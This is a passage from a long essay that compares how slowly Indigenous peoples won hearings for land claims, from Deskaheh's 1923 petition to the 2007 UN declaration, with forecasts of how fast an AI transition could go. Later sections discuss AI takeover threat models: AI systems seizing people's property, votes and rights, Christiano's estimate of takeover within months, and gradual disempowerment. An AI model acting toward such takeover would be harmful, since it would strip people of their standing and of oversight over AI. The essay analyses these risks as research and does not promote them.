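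The claim of the Yorta Yorta people, whose country lies along the Murray River in south-eastern Australia, better shows the effect a precedent can have. It was the first to reach trial under the Native Title Act, so the claimants could rely on both Mabo and a statute. The registrar accepted their application in May 1994, and the trial began in October 1996. About 500 other parties initially took part, according to the Federal Court of Australia, and the judge sat for 114 days and heard 201 witnesses. The claimants lost, and the High Court of Australia dismissed their last appeal in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002). That decision came in December 2002, eight and a half years after the registrar accepted the claim, which was only slightly less time than Mabo had taken.

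Mabo did save a great deal of time in another way, because once the High Court had rejected terra nullius, claims could proceed side by side and governments had a reason to settle the ones they expected to lose. Five hundred claims that each took ten years would have needed five thousand years if heard one after another.

But this helped some peoples much more than others, because the more thoroughly a people had lost their land, the harder it was to prove that it had been theirs. The trial judge ruled against the Yorta Yorta because he thought the "tide of history" had washed away their traditional laws and customs, on which native title depends. Settlers had occupied their country in the nineteenth century, whereas the Meriam had kept their gardens and could tell a judge who owned each one. Mabo's lawyers had also considered a second test case, for the people of the Yarrabah reserve near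 Cairns, whose ancestors the government had moved there from several territories. Keon-Cohen doubts that their evidence would have been any stronger, because they had lost so much more of their culture.

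## An international movement: from a 1923 petition to the UN declaration of 2007

The Yorta Yorta, like the Cowichan and the Lakota, had to bring their claim against a state in that state's own courts. In 1923 the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six nations also known as the Iroquois, tried to avoid this. They sent a chief to Geneva to bring a case against Canada before the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations.

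The League never debated the case. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007, 84 years after the petition. For most of that time no international body would hear Indigenous peoples at all, although the gap of about three generations seems to support the premise that such movements are slow. Once drafting began, the declaration took 22 years.

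### Why no state carried Deskaheh's petition through

The Haudenosaunee had fought for Britain in the American Revolution, and in 1784 a British governor granted them about 950,000 acres along the Grand River, in what is now southern Ontario. They considered themselves Britain's allies, not its subjects. When Britain handed Indian affairs to the new Canadian parliament in 1867, the Haudenosaunee denied that Canada had any authority over them.

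Levi General, a farmer and former logger, became a chief in 1917 and took the title Deskaheh. In 1921 he carried a petition to London. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, met him briefly, and the Colonial Office sent the petition back to Canada. The Canadian government then offered a commission of three Ontario judges whose decision would be final. After weeks of debate, the Haudenosaunee council split, and the faction that prevailed would accept only an international tribunal. It had reason to distrust such a commission. An Ontario judge had ruled in 1921 that no Indians in the province were exempt from its general law, and he was on friendly terms with the official who ran Canada's Indian department.

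Only a member state could bring a dispute to the League, so Deskaheh and his lawyer went to the Dutch embassy in Washington and cited seventeenth-century treaties between the Dutch and the Mohawk, one of the six nations. The Dutch foreign minister agreed to forward the petition but took no position on it. The newspaper Two Row Times dates the Dutch request to 26 April 1923.

The petition relied on a League rule that let a non-member state bring a dispute with a member, so the Haudenosaunee had to argue that they were a state. According to a Haudenosaunee account published by Cultural Survival, Canada got Britain's help to stop Deskaheh from speaking on the grounds that his people were not members, and the Haudenosaunee responded by applying for membership. Canada replied that the Haudenosaunee were British subjects, and argued that if old treaties proved sovereignty, the country would be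 dotted with independent Indian states.

The League's staff left the petition off the agenda. Ireland, Panama, Persia and Estonia then asked for a debate, and Britain tried to change their minds. It told Panama that it resented interference in the empire's internal affairs, and a British ambassador remarked that the Dutch might find their own subjects in the East Indies complaining to the League. All four governments dropped the matter. None had much to gain from it, and under the sponsorship rule Britain only had to discourage a handful of governments to keep the case from being heard.

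In 1924 Canada dissolved the Haudenosaunee council and replaced it with an elected one. Most eligible voters boycotted the elections, and the old council still exists. Canada also refused to let Deskaheh back in, and he died in New York State in 1925. History Beyond Borders' *Six Nations* covers the international campaign until 1931, including a second appeal under another chief, Jake Lewis.

Deskaheh, with whom histories of the UN declaration often begin, wanted other states to treat the Haudenosaunee as one of them. The declaration of 2007 instead sets out the rights of peoples who live inside states. Indigenous Watchdog's *Current Problems* reports that Steve Jacobs, who now holds Deskaheh's title, said in Geneva in 2023 that he would not address the United Nations until it recognised the Haudenosaunee as a government. The UN has still not done so, more than a century after Deskaheh's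 petition.

### How Indigenous delegates got into the UN

Few Indigenous peoples could have mounted a campaign like Deskaheh's alone. Canada made it harder between 1927 and 1951, when raising money for an Indian claim without the government's permission was an offence.

National organisations formed from the 1940s onward. Tribal delegates founded the National Congress of American Indians in 1944, and it lobbied for the Indian Claims Commission, which later heard the Lakota claim. Sámi groups in Norway, Sweden and Finland formed a joint council in 1956, and campaigners in Australia set up a federal council for Aboriginal advancement in 1958. These organisations mostly lobbied their own governments, but they gave Indigenous peoples leaders who could speak for more than one community and had some money to travel.

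Decolonisation gave Indigenous peoples an argument for their own claims. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination, meaning the right to decide their own political status. Dozens of colonies became independent and joined the UN. But the Assembly treated a colony as a territory geographically separate from the country that ruled it, which in practice meant overseas. The Lakota and the Yorta Yorta lived inside the countries that ruled them, so the new rules did not directly help them.

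In 1971 the UN authorised a study of discrimination against Indigenous populations. José Martínez Cobo, an Ecuadorian diplomat, was its official author, but Augusto Willemsen Díaz, a Guatemalan lawyer on the UN staff, did much of the work. The study took more than a decade and gave sympathetic officials a reason to stay in touch with Indigenous organisations long before any UN body had a duty to listen to them.

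Those organisations were starting to work across borders. George Manuel, a Secwépemc leader from British Columbia, visited Māori, Aboriginal and Sámi communities in the early 1970s and helped found the World Council of Indigenous Peoples in 1975. The International Indian Treaty Council, formed on the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in 1974, organised a conference at the UN's Geneva offices in 1977 with help from Mapuche leaders exiled from Chile. Indigenous delegates from across the Americas could now speak in the city where the League had refused to hear Deskaheh, and they drew up their own declaration of principles.

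The UN created a Working Group on Indigenous Populations in 1982. It stood near the bottom of the UN hierarchy and consisted of five experts who did not represent governments. Its first chair, the Norwegian lawyer Asbjørn Eide, let any Indigenous person who attended speak, even if their organisation had no UN accreditation. Sixty years earlier, Deskaheh had needed a state to sponsor him. From 1985, a UN fund helped some Indigenous representatives pay for the trip to Geneva.

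### Twenty-two years of drafting

The working group began drafting a declaration in 1985. Erica-Irene Daes, a Greek lawyer who chaired the group from 1984 to 2001, wrote the early versions. Indigenous delegates proposed wording and argued over it at each annual session. The group's expert members agreed on a text in 1993, and their parent body approved it the next year.

Governments had not agreed to any of the draft declaration. In 1995 they set up a working group of their own, in which Indigenous delegates could speak but only states could decide. The group worked by consensus, so any government could hold up an article. In 1996 many of the Indigenous delegates walked out in protest at their limited role. After nearly ten years, states had provisionally accepted two of the 45 articles.

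Self-determination was the hardest issue, since many governments feared it would give Indigenous peoples a right to secede. Diplomats argued for years over whether to write "people" or "peoples", because international treaties grant self-determination to "all peoples". Governments also objected to rights over traditional lands that other people now owned, and to the principle that states should get Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before approving projects on their land. Some thought this amounted to a veto. Others, including France and Britain, objected to human rights that belonged to groups.

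Many Indigenous delegates also held firm. They regarded the 1993 text as a minimum and for years opposed any change to it. They had reason to fear that governments would weaken it, but their stance delayed a compromise.

The chair of the states' group finally wrote a compromise text himself, and the new Human Rights Council adopted it on 29 June 2006 by a vote, without consensus. African states then asked for more time. Several had fought to keep their borders intact after independence and worried about secession, and some argued that nearly all Africans were indigenous. Decolonisation had helped to start the movement, but some of the states it created now delayed the declaration. In December 2006 the General Assembly postponed its decision but resolved to make it before its session ended the following September (United Nations, 2007). The main concession was a clause stating that nothing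 in the declaration authorises anyone to break up a state.

On 13 September 2007, 143 states voted for the declaration and 11 abstained. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No international hearing | 1923 to 1977 | 54 years |
| Getting a forum and a decision to draft | 1977 to 1985 | 8 years |
| Drafting by experts and Indigenous delegates | 1985 to 1993 | 8 years |
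| Approval by the experts' parent body and handover to states | 1993 to 1995 | 2 years |
| Negotiation among states | 1995 to 2006 | 11 years |
| Final changes and adoption | 2006 to 2007 | 1 year |

The 54 years in the first row depend partly on the choice of starting point. There was little international campaigning between 1931 and the 1970s, so campaigners were not being turned away for that whole time. If the count starts at the Geneva conference, the whole movement took 30 years, or about one generation.

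A declaration can be written in much less than two decades. A UN committee drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights between early 1947 and late 1948. It was also non-binding, but governments wanted it, and it did not raise the question of who owned the land they governed. The experts and Indigenous delegates spent eight years on their draft of the Indigenous declaration, and some of that time probably went into reaching agreement among peoples who had never worked together. The next eleven years were mostly a dispute about power, which better drafting could not have settled.

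### What the declaration binds states to do

In the preamble to the 2007 declaration, the United Nations expresses concern about historic injustices against indigenous peoples, including "colonization and dispossession of their lands, territories and resources". The articles set out rights to self-government, traditional lands, and redress for land taken without consent. One article calls for prompt decisions in disputes with states, a standard that the Black Hills claim, which took 103 years, did not meet.

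The declaration is not binding in the way a treaty is. The General Assembly can recommend such standards but cannot impose them, and no court can order a state to return land simply because it voted for the declaration. Judges can use the declaration to interpret their own country's law, and lawyers argue that some of its articles restate obligations states already have. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 of 1989 is a binding treaty on indigenous peoples' rights, but only about two dozen states have ratified it, and the four that voted against the declaration in 2007 are not among them.

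All four countries later endorsed the declaration, Australia in April 2009 and the other three in 2010. Australia, New Zealand and the United States had changed governments since the vote, but Canada had the same prime minister. Endorsement was probably easier because it required little of them. The United States, for example, said it understood the articles on consent to require consultation with tribes, but not necessarily their agreement.

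A country has to pass its own law to give the declaration legal force. Bolivia did so within two months of the vote. British Columbia followed in 2019 and Canada's federal parliament in 2021. New Zealand's new coalition government, by contrast, agreed in 2023 to stop work on a plan for carrying out the declaration.

British Columbia's law requires the province to bring its laws into line with the declaration over time (Depner, *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson, but opposes DRIPA repeal*, 2026). The legislature passed it unanimously. In December 2025, in a case about mining claims, the province's appeal court held that the obligations were enforceable (Fraser Valley News Network, *First Nations “Lawyering Up”as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward*, 2026). Premier David Eby, whose party had brought in the law, then planned to suspend it, but backed down in April 2026 after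 many First Nations leaders objected (The Canadian Press, *Elections BC allows petition bid for Indigenous law's repeal to proceed*, 2026).

His Conservative opponent, Lorne Doerkson, went further and told reporters in September that he would repeal the law (Waters (2026), in *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). The Conservatives won a majority in the October election, which Eby had called early (Weichel (2026), in *B.C. Conservatives win majority government, CTV News declares*). On 24 November, four days after taking office, Doerkson published instructions to his ministers (Angus (2026), in *What Lorne Doerkson’s new mandate letters mean for Squamish*) that included repeal. The law was still in force in early December, and a repeal bill could come in spring 2027.

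The law had unanimous support while it looked like a long-term programme, but lost much of that support within months of a court treating it as an enforceable duty. Repeal would not end the Cowichan case, because Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal title separately. But Robert Phillips, a First Nations leader, told Depner that the law is a way to put those rights into practice, and he expects more disputes to end up in court without it.

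### A faster campaign: the rights of peasants

La Via Campesina, an international federation of peasant and small farmers' organisations founded in 1993, is a useful comparison because it also sought a UN declaration of rights. It published its own declaration of peasants' rights in 2008. The Human Rights Council set up a working group of states in 2012 and adopted a text in September 2018. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Peasants that December.

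| | Indigenous peoples | Peasants |
|---|---|---|
| From an international organisation to adoption | 33 years (1974 to 2007) | 25 years (1993 to 2018) |
| From the start of drafting or a first published text to adoption | 22 years (1985 to 2007) | 10 years (2008 to 2018) |
| Negotiation among states, up to the Human Rights Council's vote | 11 years (1995 to 2006) | 6 years (2012 to 2018) |
| Final vote (for, against, abstaining) | 143, 4, 11 | 121, 8, 54 |

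The second row somewhat understates how long the peasants took, since they had discussed their text for several years before publishing it. Even so, their negotiations were much shorter. They already had a draft when they arrived, and they did not have to persuade the UN to let the people affected take part. Bolivia, whose president had led a coca growers' union, chaired the states' working group and wanted it to succeed. A rise in world food prices in 2007 and 2008 had also made governments pay more attention to farming.

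The peasants also moved faster partly because they could copy the Indigenous declaration's wording and its idea of group rights, which Indigenous delegates had already spent time developing. They were also asking for less. Governments disliked some of the articles on land and seeds, but nobody expected farmers to secede, and the peasants did not claim to have owned the country before the state existed.

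Their supporters put the text to a vote while many governments still had objections. That saved time but left 54 states abstaining, nearly five times as many as in 2007. Australia, New Zealand and the United States voted against this declaration, as they had against the 2007 one.

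## How fast an AI transition could go: forecasts from months to decades

The peasants' declaration took ten years from first published text to adoption, which was quick by United Nations standards. Some forecasters think AI could take less than a year to go from replacing a company's programmers to far surpassing the best people at almost everything. Others expect AI to take decades to change the economy.

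The forecasts disagree partly because they predict different things. Some give the date when AI will reach a certain level of ability. Others give the length of the takeoff, the part of an AI transition in which capabilities rise from roughly human level to far above it. Still others estimate how long people and organisations will take to put AI to use. A very fast takeoff could therefore begin late, and a decades-long transition could include a takeoff of a few months.

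### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies improve their models by using more chips and by finding better training methods. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding those methods. As AI systems take over more of this work, each better method produces AI that is better at research, so the next improvement may come sooner.

But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each gain takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if AI's research ability improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

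Small differences in this balance matter greatly. Suppose AI doubles the speed of AI research and keeps doubling it, and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make research about a thousand times faster.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30 percent less time than the one before | About 19 months |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 20 percent more time than the one before | About 13 years |

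The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has tried to work out which row is closest to the truth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2020 piece on the Spanish conquests, leads it. The group's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates fell after 2027.

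The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI learns to write code. The stage ends with an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace an AI company's whole programming staff.
2. AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI can do all the company's research without people.
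3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Faster coding helps less with each stage, because a company that can program any experiment in minutes still needs chips to run it. In the later stages, the speed depends mainly on research taste. The group estimates how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than average researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

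With median values for all of these, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38 percent of the group's simulations, the doublings speed up, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the top row of the table, which is roughly what the group had assumed for *AI 2027*. The median case is faster than the bottom row suggests because companies would also be adding chips.

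### What the AI Futures Project forecast, and how it changed

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of an automated coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three years.

The model alone had given 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to change than software, so they affect the three-year figure most. He also thought that companies with almost unlimited AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer chips.

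These percentages combine data and judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's values rest on evidence and the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would go than on when it would start. Programmers already use AI, so forecasters can extend trends in coding, but nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

The group's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than either had expected.

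In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added simulated training runs to its takeoff model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the model, a company that discovers a better method now has to train a new AI system before it gets the benefit, and training takes time and chips.

The August update also gave a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would be equivalent to making them about twenty times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from one to nineteen times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

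Kokotajlo's estimate depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work now, which is uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a fourfold speed-up, while a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low. If the true figure in August was 1.2 and the rest of his estimate was right, his date would move to about May 2029.

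From August onward, the AI Futures Project also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, but the group had not been clear about it. The forecasts therefore leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might choose. They are better read as estimates of how fast a transition could go than of how fast it will go, and the argument from speed needs only the former.

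Other models give later dates and don't forecast takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill and makes some deliberately conservative assumptions. If superhuman taste made research many times more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model implies.

### A century of technical change in under ten years

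In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of progress across technology as a whole in less than a decade. That is a speed-up factor of more than ten, meaning that each calendar year would bring, on average, more than ten years of change at the earlier rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the amount of research the world does. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The amount of work AI systems can do grows far faster, because companies run more chips each year and get more out of each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this amount was multiplying by about 25 every year.

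This growth hardly affects total research while AI does only a tiny share of it. It starts to matter once AI does as much research as people. If AI's contribution then grew 25-fold in a year while the human contribution stayed about the same, the world would be doing thirteen times as much research by the end of that year.

Doing a century of research in a decade is also more feasible than it sounds. If research effort grew by 4 percent a year, the next hundred years would contain roughly 1,200 times as much research as the first year. To fit that into a decade, the world would have to average about 120 times its current research effort each year. At the growth rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, AI would reach that level less than two years after matching human research effort.

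There is good reason to expect technology to speed up far less than research effort does. A thousand AI systems working at once may duplicate each other's ideas, and someone still has to build the factory or wait for patients in a medical trial to get better. But these limits would have to be very strong to cancel out an increase in research effort of a hundredfold or more.

This forecast can hold even if takeoff is fairly gradual and the doublings in AI research don't keep getting faster, as long as AI becomes able to do most research and companies can run a great deal of AI. It is therefore easier to accept than a forecast of superintelligence within a year, but it still implies an extremely fast transition.

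MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that human thought and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. People would still need to sleep, and elections would still come every few years. If technology changed ten times as fast, a parliament elected for four years would face forty years' worth of technical change before the next election. At ten times the speed, the American and Soviet governments would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, instead of thirteen days.

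AI could help officials gather evidence and compare options faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare to use it for this. But some parts of a decision take time because people need to change their minds or come to trust each other. Faster analysis would have saved only some of the time that Victoria's government needed to understand what a treaty would mean.

### Slow adoption, and loss of influence without a jump

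The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but only as fast as people could reorganise to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a new AI method from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first electric power stations, when owners redesigned whole buildings and retrained their workers. A hospital or bank that wants to use AI may likewise need new procedures, new insurance and a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

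Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that better AI automatically means more powerful AI, because an organisation decides what its AI systems may do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. On this view, people would keep making the important decisions throughout a long transition.

Software is the main counterexample so far. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. But programmers can adopt a tool without rebuilding an office, and a computer can often check whether their code works, so the speed of adoption in software is a poor guide to hospitals or courts. Fast adoption in software may still be enough to produce a fast takeoff, because AI research is mostly done in software companies.

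In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described by the AI Futures Project, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of every occupation was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording, since the researchers gave different answers to questions that should have had similar ones, but part of it may reflect a belief that employers will take a long time to use what AI can do. The survey is also old by the standards of the field.

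People could lose influence even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen without a takeoff and without any AI system trying to seize power.

Their starting point is that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, so even a ruler who cares nothing for them has some reason to keep them fed and educated. Elections and laws add to this protection, but a government that can manage without its citizens has less reason to respect election results or obey the law.

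Suppose AI replaces people in one job after another. Each replacement may make sense on its own, and a company that keeps its workers may lose business to one that replaces them. Over time, more of a government's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and less from taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. The AI companies can also spend some of their profits on influencing politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to change the rules.

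This could happen without anyone losing the vote. People could keep electing governments whose decisions matter less and less to their lives, or whose choices are limited by competition with states that use AI more freely. Slow adoption would give them longer to notice and respond. But there might be no single event that made enough people want to respond, and the workers or voters best placed to object might already have lost much of their bargaining power.

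This mechanism is plausible, and parts of it are familiar from oil states. Kulveit and colleagues do not show how many people AI would have to replace before governments stopped depending on the rest, and they give no timeline. The process could take decades, or it could happen within a decade if a speed-up factor of ten applies.

### What the measurements show in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take people an hour. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks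 with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If the trend continued until late 2027, models would complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

The trend has held up fairly well to outside checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

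The same multiple can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This may have made some of the earlier progress look more impressive than it was. It does not explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models could already do tasks longer than those in the easier range by then.

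A bigger problem is that much real work has no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower starting point.

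Data from inside AI companies also look less dramatic than the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's work with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. The METR-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

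If that gap stayed the same, it would delay a transition by only about a year and a half at the current rate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, dates based on METR's trend could be wrong by many years.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

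Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. On a combined index of benchmark scores, they found a speed-up of 1.9 times, but only 1.4 times when they included models from every developer. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

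Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. The public case rests mainly on the benchmark index.

Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

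1. Progress comes from chips as well as from better methods. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, getting two to three times the output from the same chips takes the square of that in work, or four to nine times as much.
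3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers must now be working ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to tenfold. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the second step depends heavily on the assumption that work and chips matter equally. If Cotra is right, the supply of chips strongly limits progress, since a tenfold increase in researchers' speed has only doubled the rate of progress.

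It is unclear whether that will stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it, but the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether the next doubling will take more or less time than the last.

METR's tests of judgement give some reason to doubt that it will come sooner. Models that cannot yet design a useful evaluation may also be poor at choosing which experiments to run. AI can make research much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try. But in the AI Futures Project's model, skill at choosing experiments, or research taste, determines whether takeoff speeds up or slows down. So far, the evidence for automation is strongest in coding and much weaker in research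 taste.

However, in August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The tasks had checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to the open-ended choices that researchers make.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again five days after METR published its assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before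 2028.

The forecasters reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in their assumptions. Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. But all these methods use evidence from the same few companies, and several depend directly on METR's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

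Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they could not determine why their model had been wrong. Their forecast changed so much in three months that it could change back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, broadly agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed development.

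These disagreements are about a year or two. The evidence now makes a fast takeoff a serious possibility, though it is too limited to show that one is likely. There is much less evidence about how quickly the rest of the economy would follow.

### The speed of capability and the speed of loss

Even a reliable forecast of superintelligence would not give the date when people would lose their standing. Mowshowitz distinguishes when AI gains a certain ability from when it changes the physical world, and both from when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. These events could happen years apart or almost together.

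Forecasts of the loss itself are rare and rest mostly on judgement. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. Neither estimate is based on a series of measurements like METR's. People have not yet lost property, votes or legal rights to AI systems on a scale that would let researchers measure a trend.

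How fast people lost their property, votes and legal rights would depend partly on how the loss happened. AI systems that seized power could take all three at once, perhaps soon after they became able to. A legislature could remove a legal right within months, as New Zealand's did with the foreshore. In the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might keep their property and votes for decades while both gave them less and less influence.

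Colonial history also suggests that the pace of dispossession depends on more than a gap in power. Queensland was far stronger than the Meriam but did not want their land, whereas settlers wanted the Yuki's valley and no government stopped them. How quickly people lost their standing to superintelligent AI would likewise depend on the goals of the AI systems, or of the people directing them, and on who could still refuse them. Measurements of AI progress don't cover either factor.

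## What the years of delay consisted of, and whether they would fit into an AI transition

People who lost some of their standing to AI systems would need a court, a parliament or another body with the power to restore it. Indigenous peoples usually spent much longer trying to get such a body to hear them than arguing in front of it.

| Case | Loss time | Waiting time | Proceeding time | Result |
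|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous Californians | About 10 years (Yuki), 17 to 25 (other inland peoples) | 76 years, or 23 if counted from the publication of the treaties | 15 years (first claim), at most 18 (second claim) | Money, no land |
| Lakota (Black Hills) | 3 years | 47 or 69 years | 49 or 30 years | Money, which the Sioux refuse |
| Ngāi Tahu | 4 years on paper, 20 for all the purchases | 136 years | 12 years | Money, an apology and the right to buy some Crown property |
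| Victoria's treaty | Varied by people | Generations | Nearly 10 years, including 10 months of talks | A treaty that the new government plans to repeal |
| Meriam (Mabo) | One day in law, never in practice | Unclear | 10 years | Native title to nearly all the islands |
| Cowichan | Unclear (village lost in the 1870s) | About 100 years (1870s to 1973) | 12 years and 9 months so far | Title to part of the land, under appeal |
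| UN declaration | Varied by people | 62 years (1923 to 1985) | 22 years | A non-binding declaration |

The figures exclude years when a forum was open but nobody had yet filed a claim, such as the four decades before the Cowichan sued.

In nearly every case the waiting lasted longer than the proceedings, often several times longer. The imbalance is probably greater for Indigenous peoples in general, because these cases include only claims that eventually got a hearing and leave out any people whose claim has never been heard, who would have had no proceedings at all.

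More of this delay was avoidable where it came from a rule, which a parliament can repeal within weeks, than where it came from waiting for a population to recover, which takes decades.

### Canada's ban on raising money for claims

Governments often kept claims out of court by limiting who could sue. California's tribes and the Lakota each needed a special act of Congress to sue. Canada went further and barred people from even preparing a claim without permission.

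Indigenous legal campaigns in Canada gained momentum in the 1920s, according to The Tyee's *When Canada Banned Indigenous People Seeking Justice* (2022). The Allied Tribes of British Columbia wanted the Privy Council in London to rule on their land title. In 1927 a parliamentary committee rejected their claims and recommended restricting the activities that had made such claims possible. Just before it reported, parliament had added Section 141 to the Indian Act. Anyone who collected money from Indians to pursue a claim now needed written permission from the head of Indian Affairs, an official of the government they wanted to sue. The penalty was a fine or up to two months in prison.

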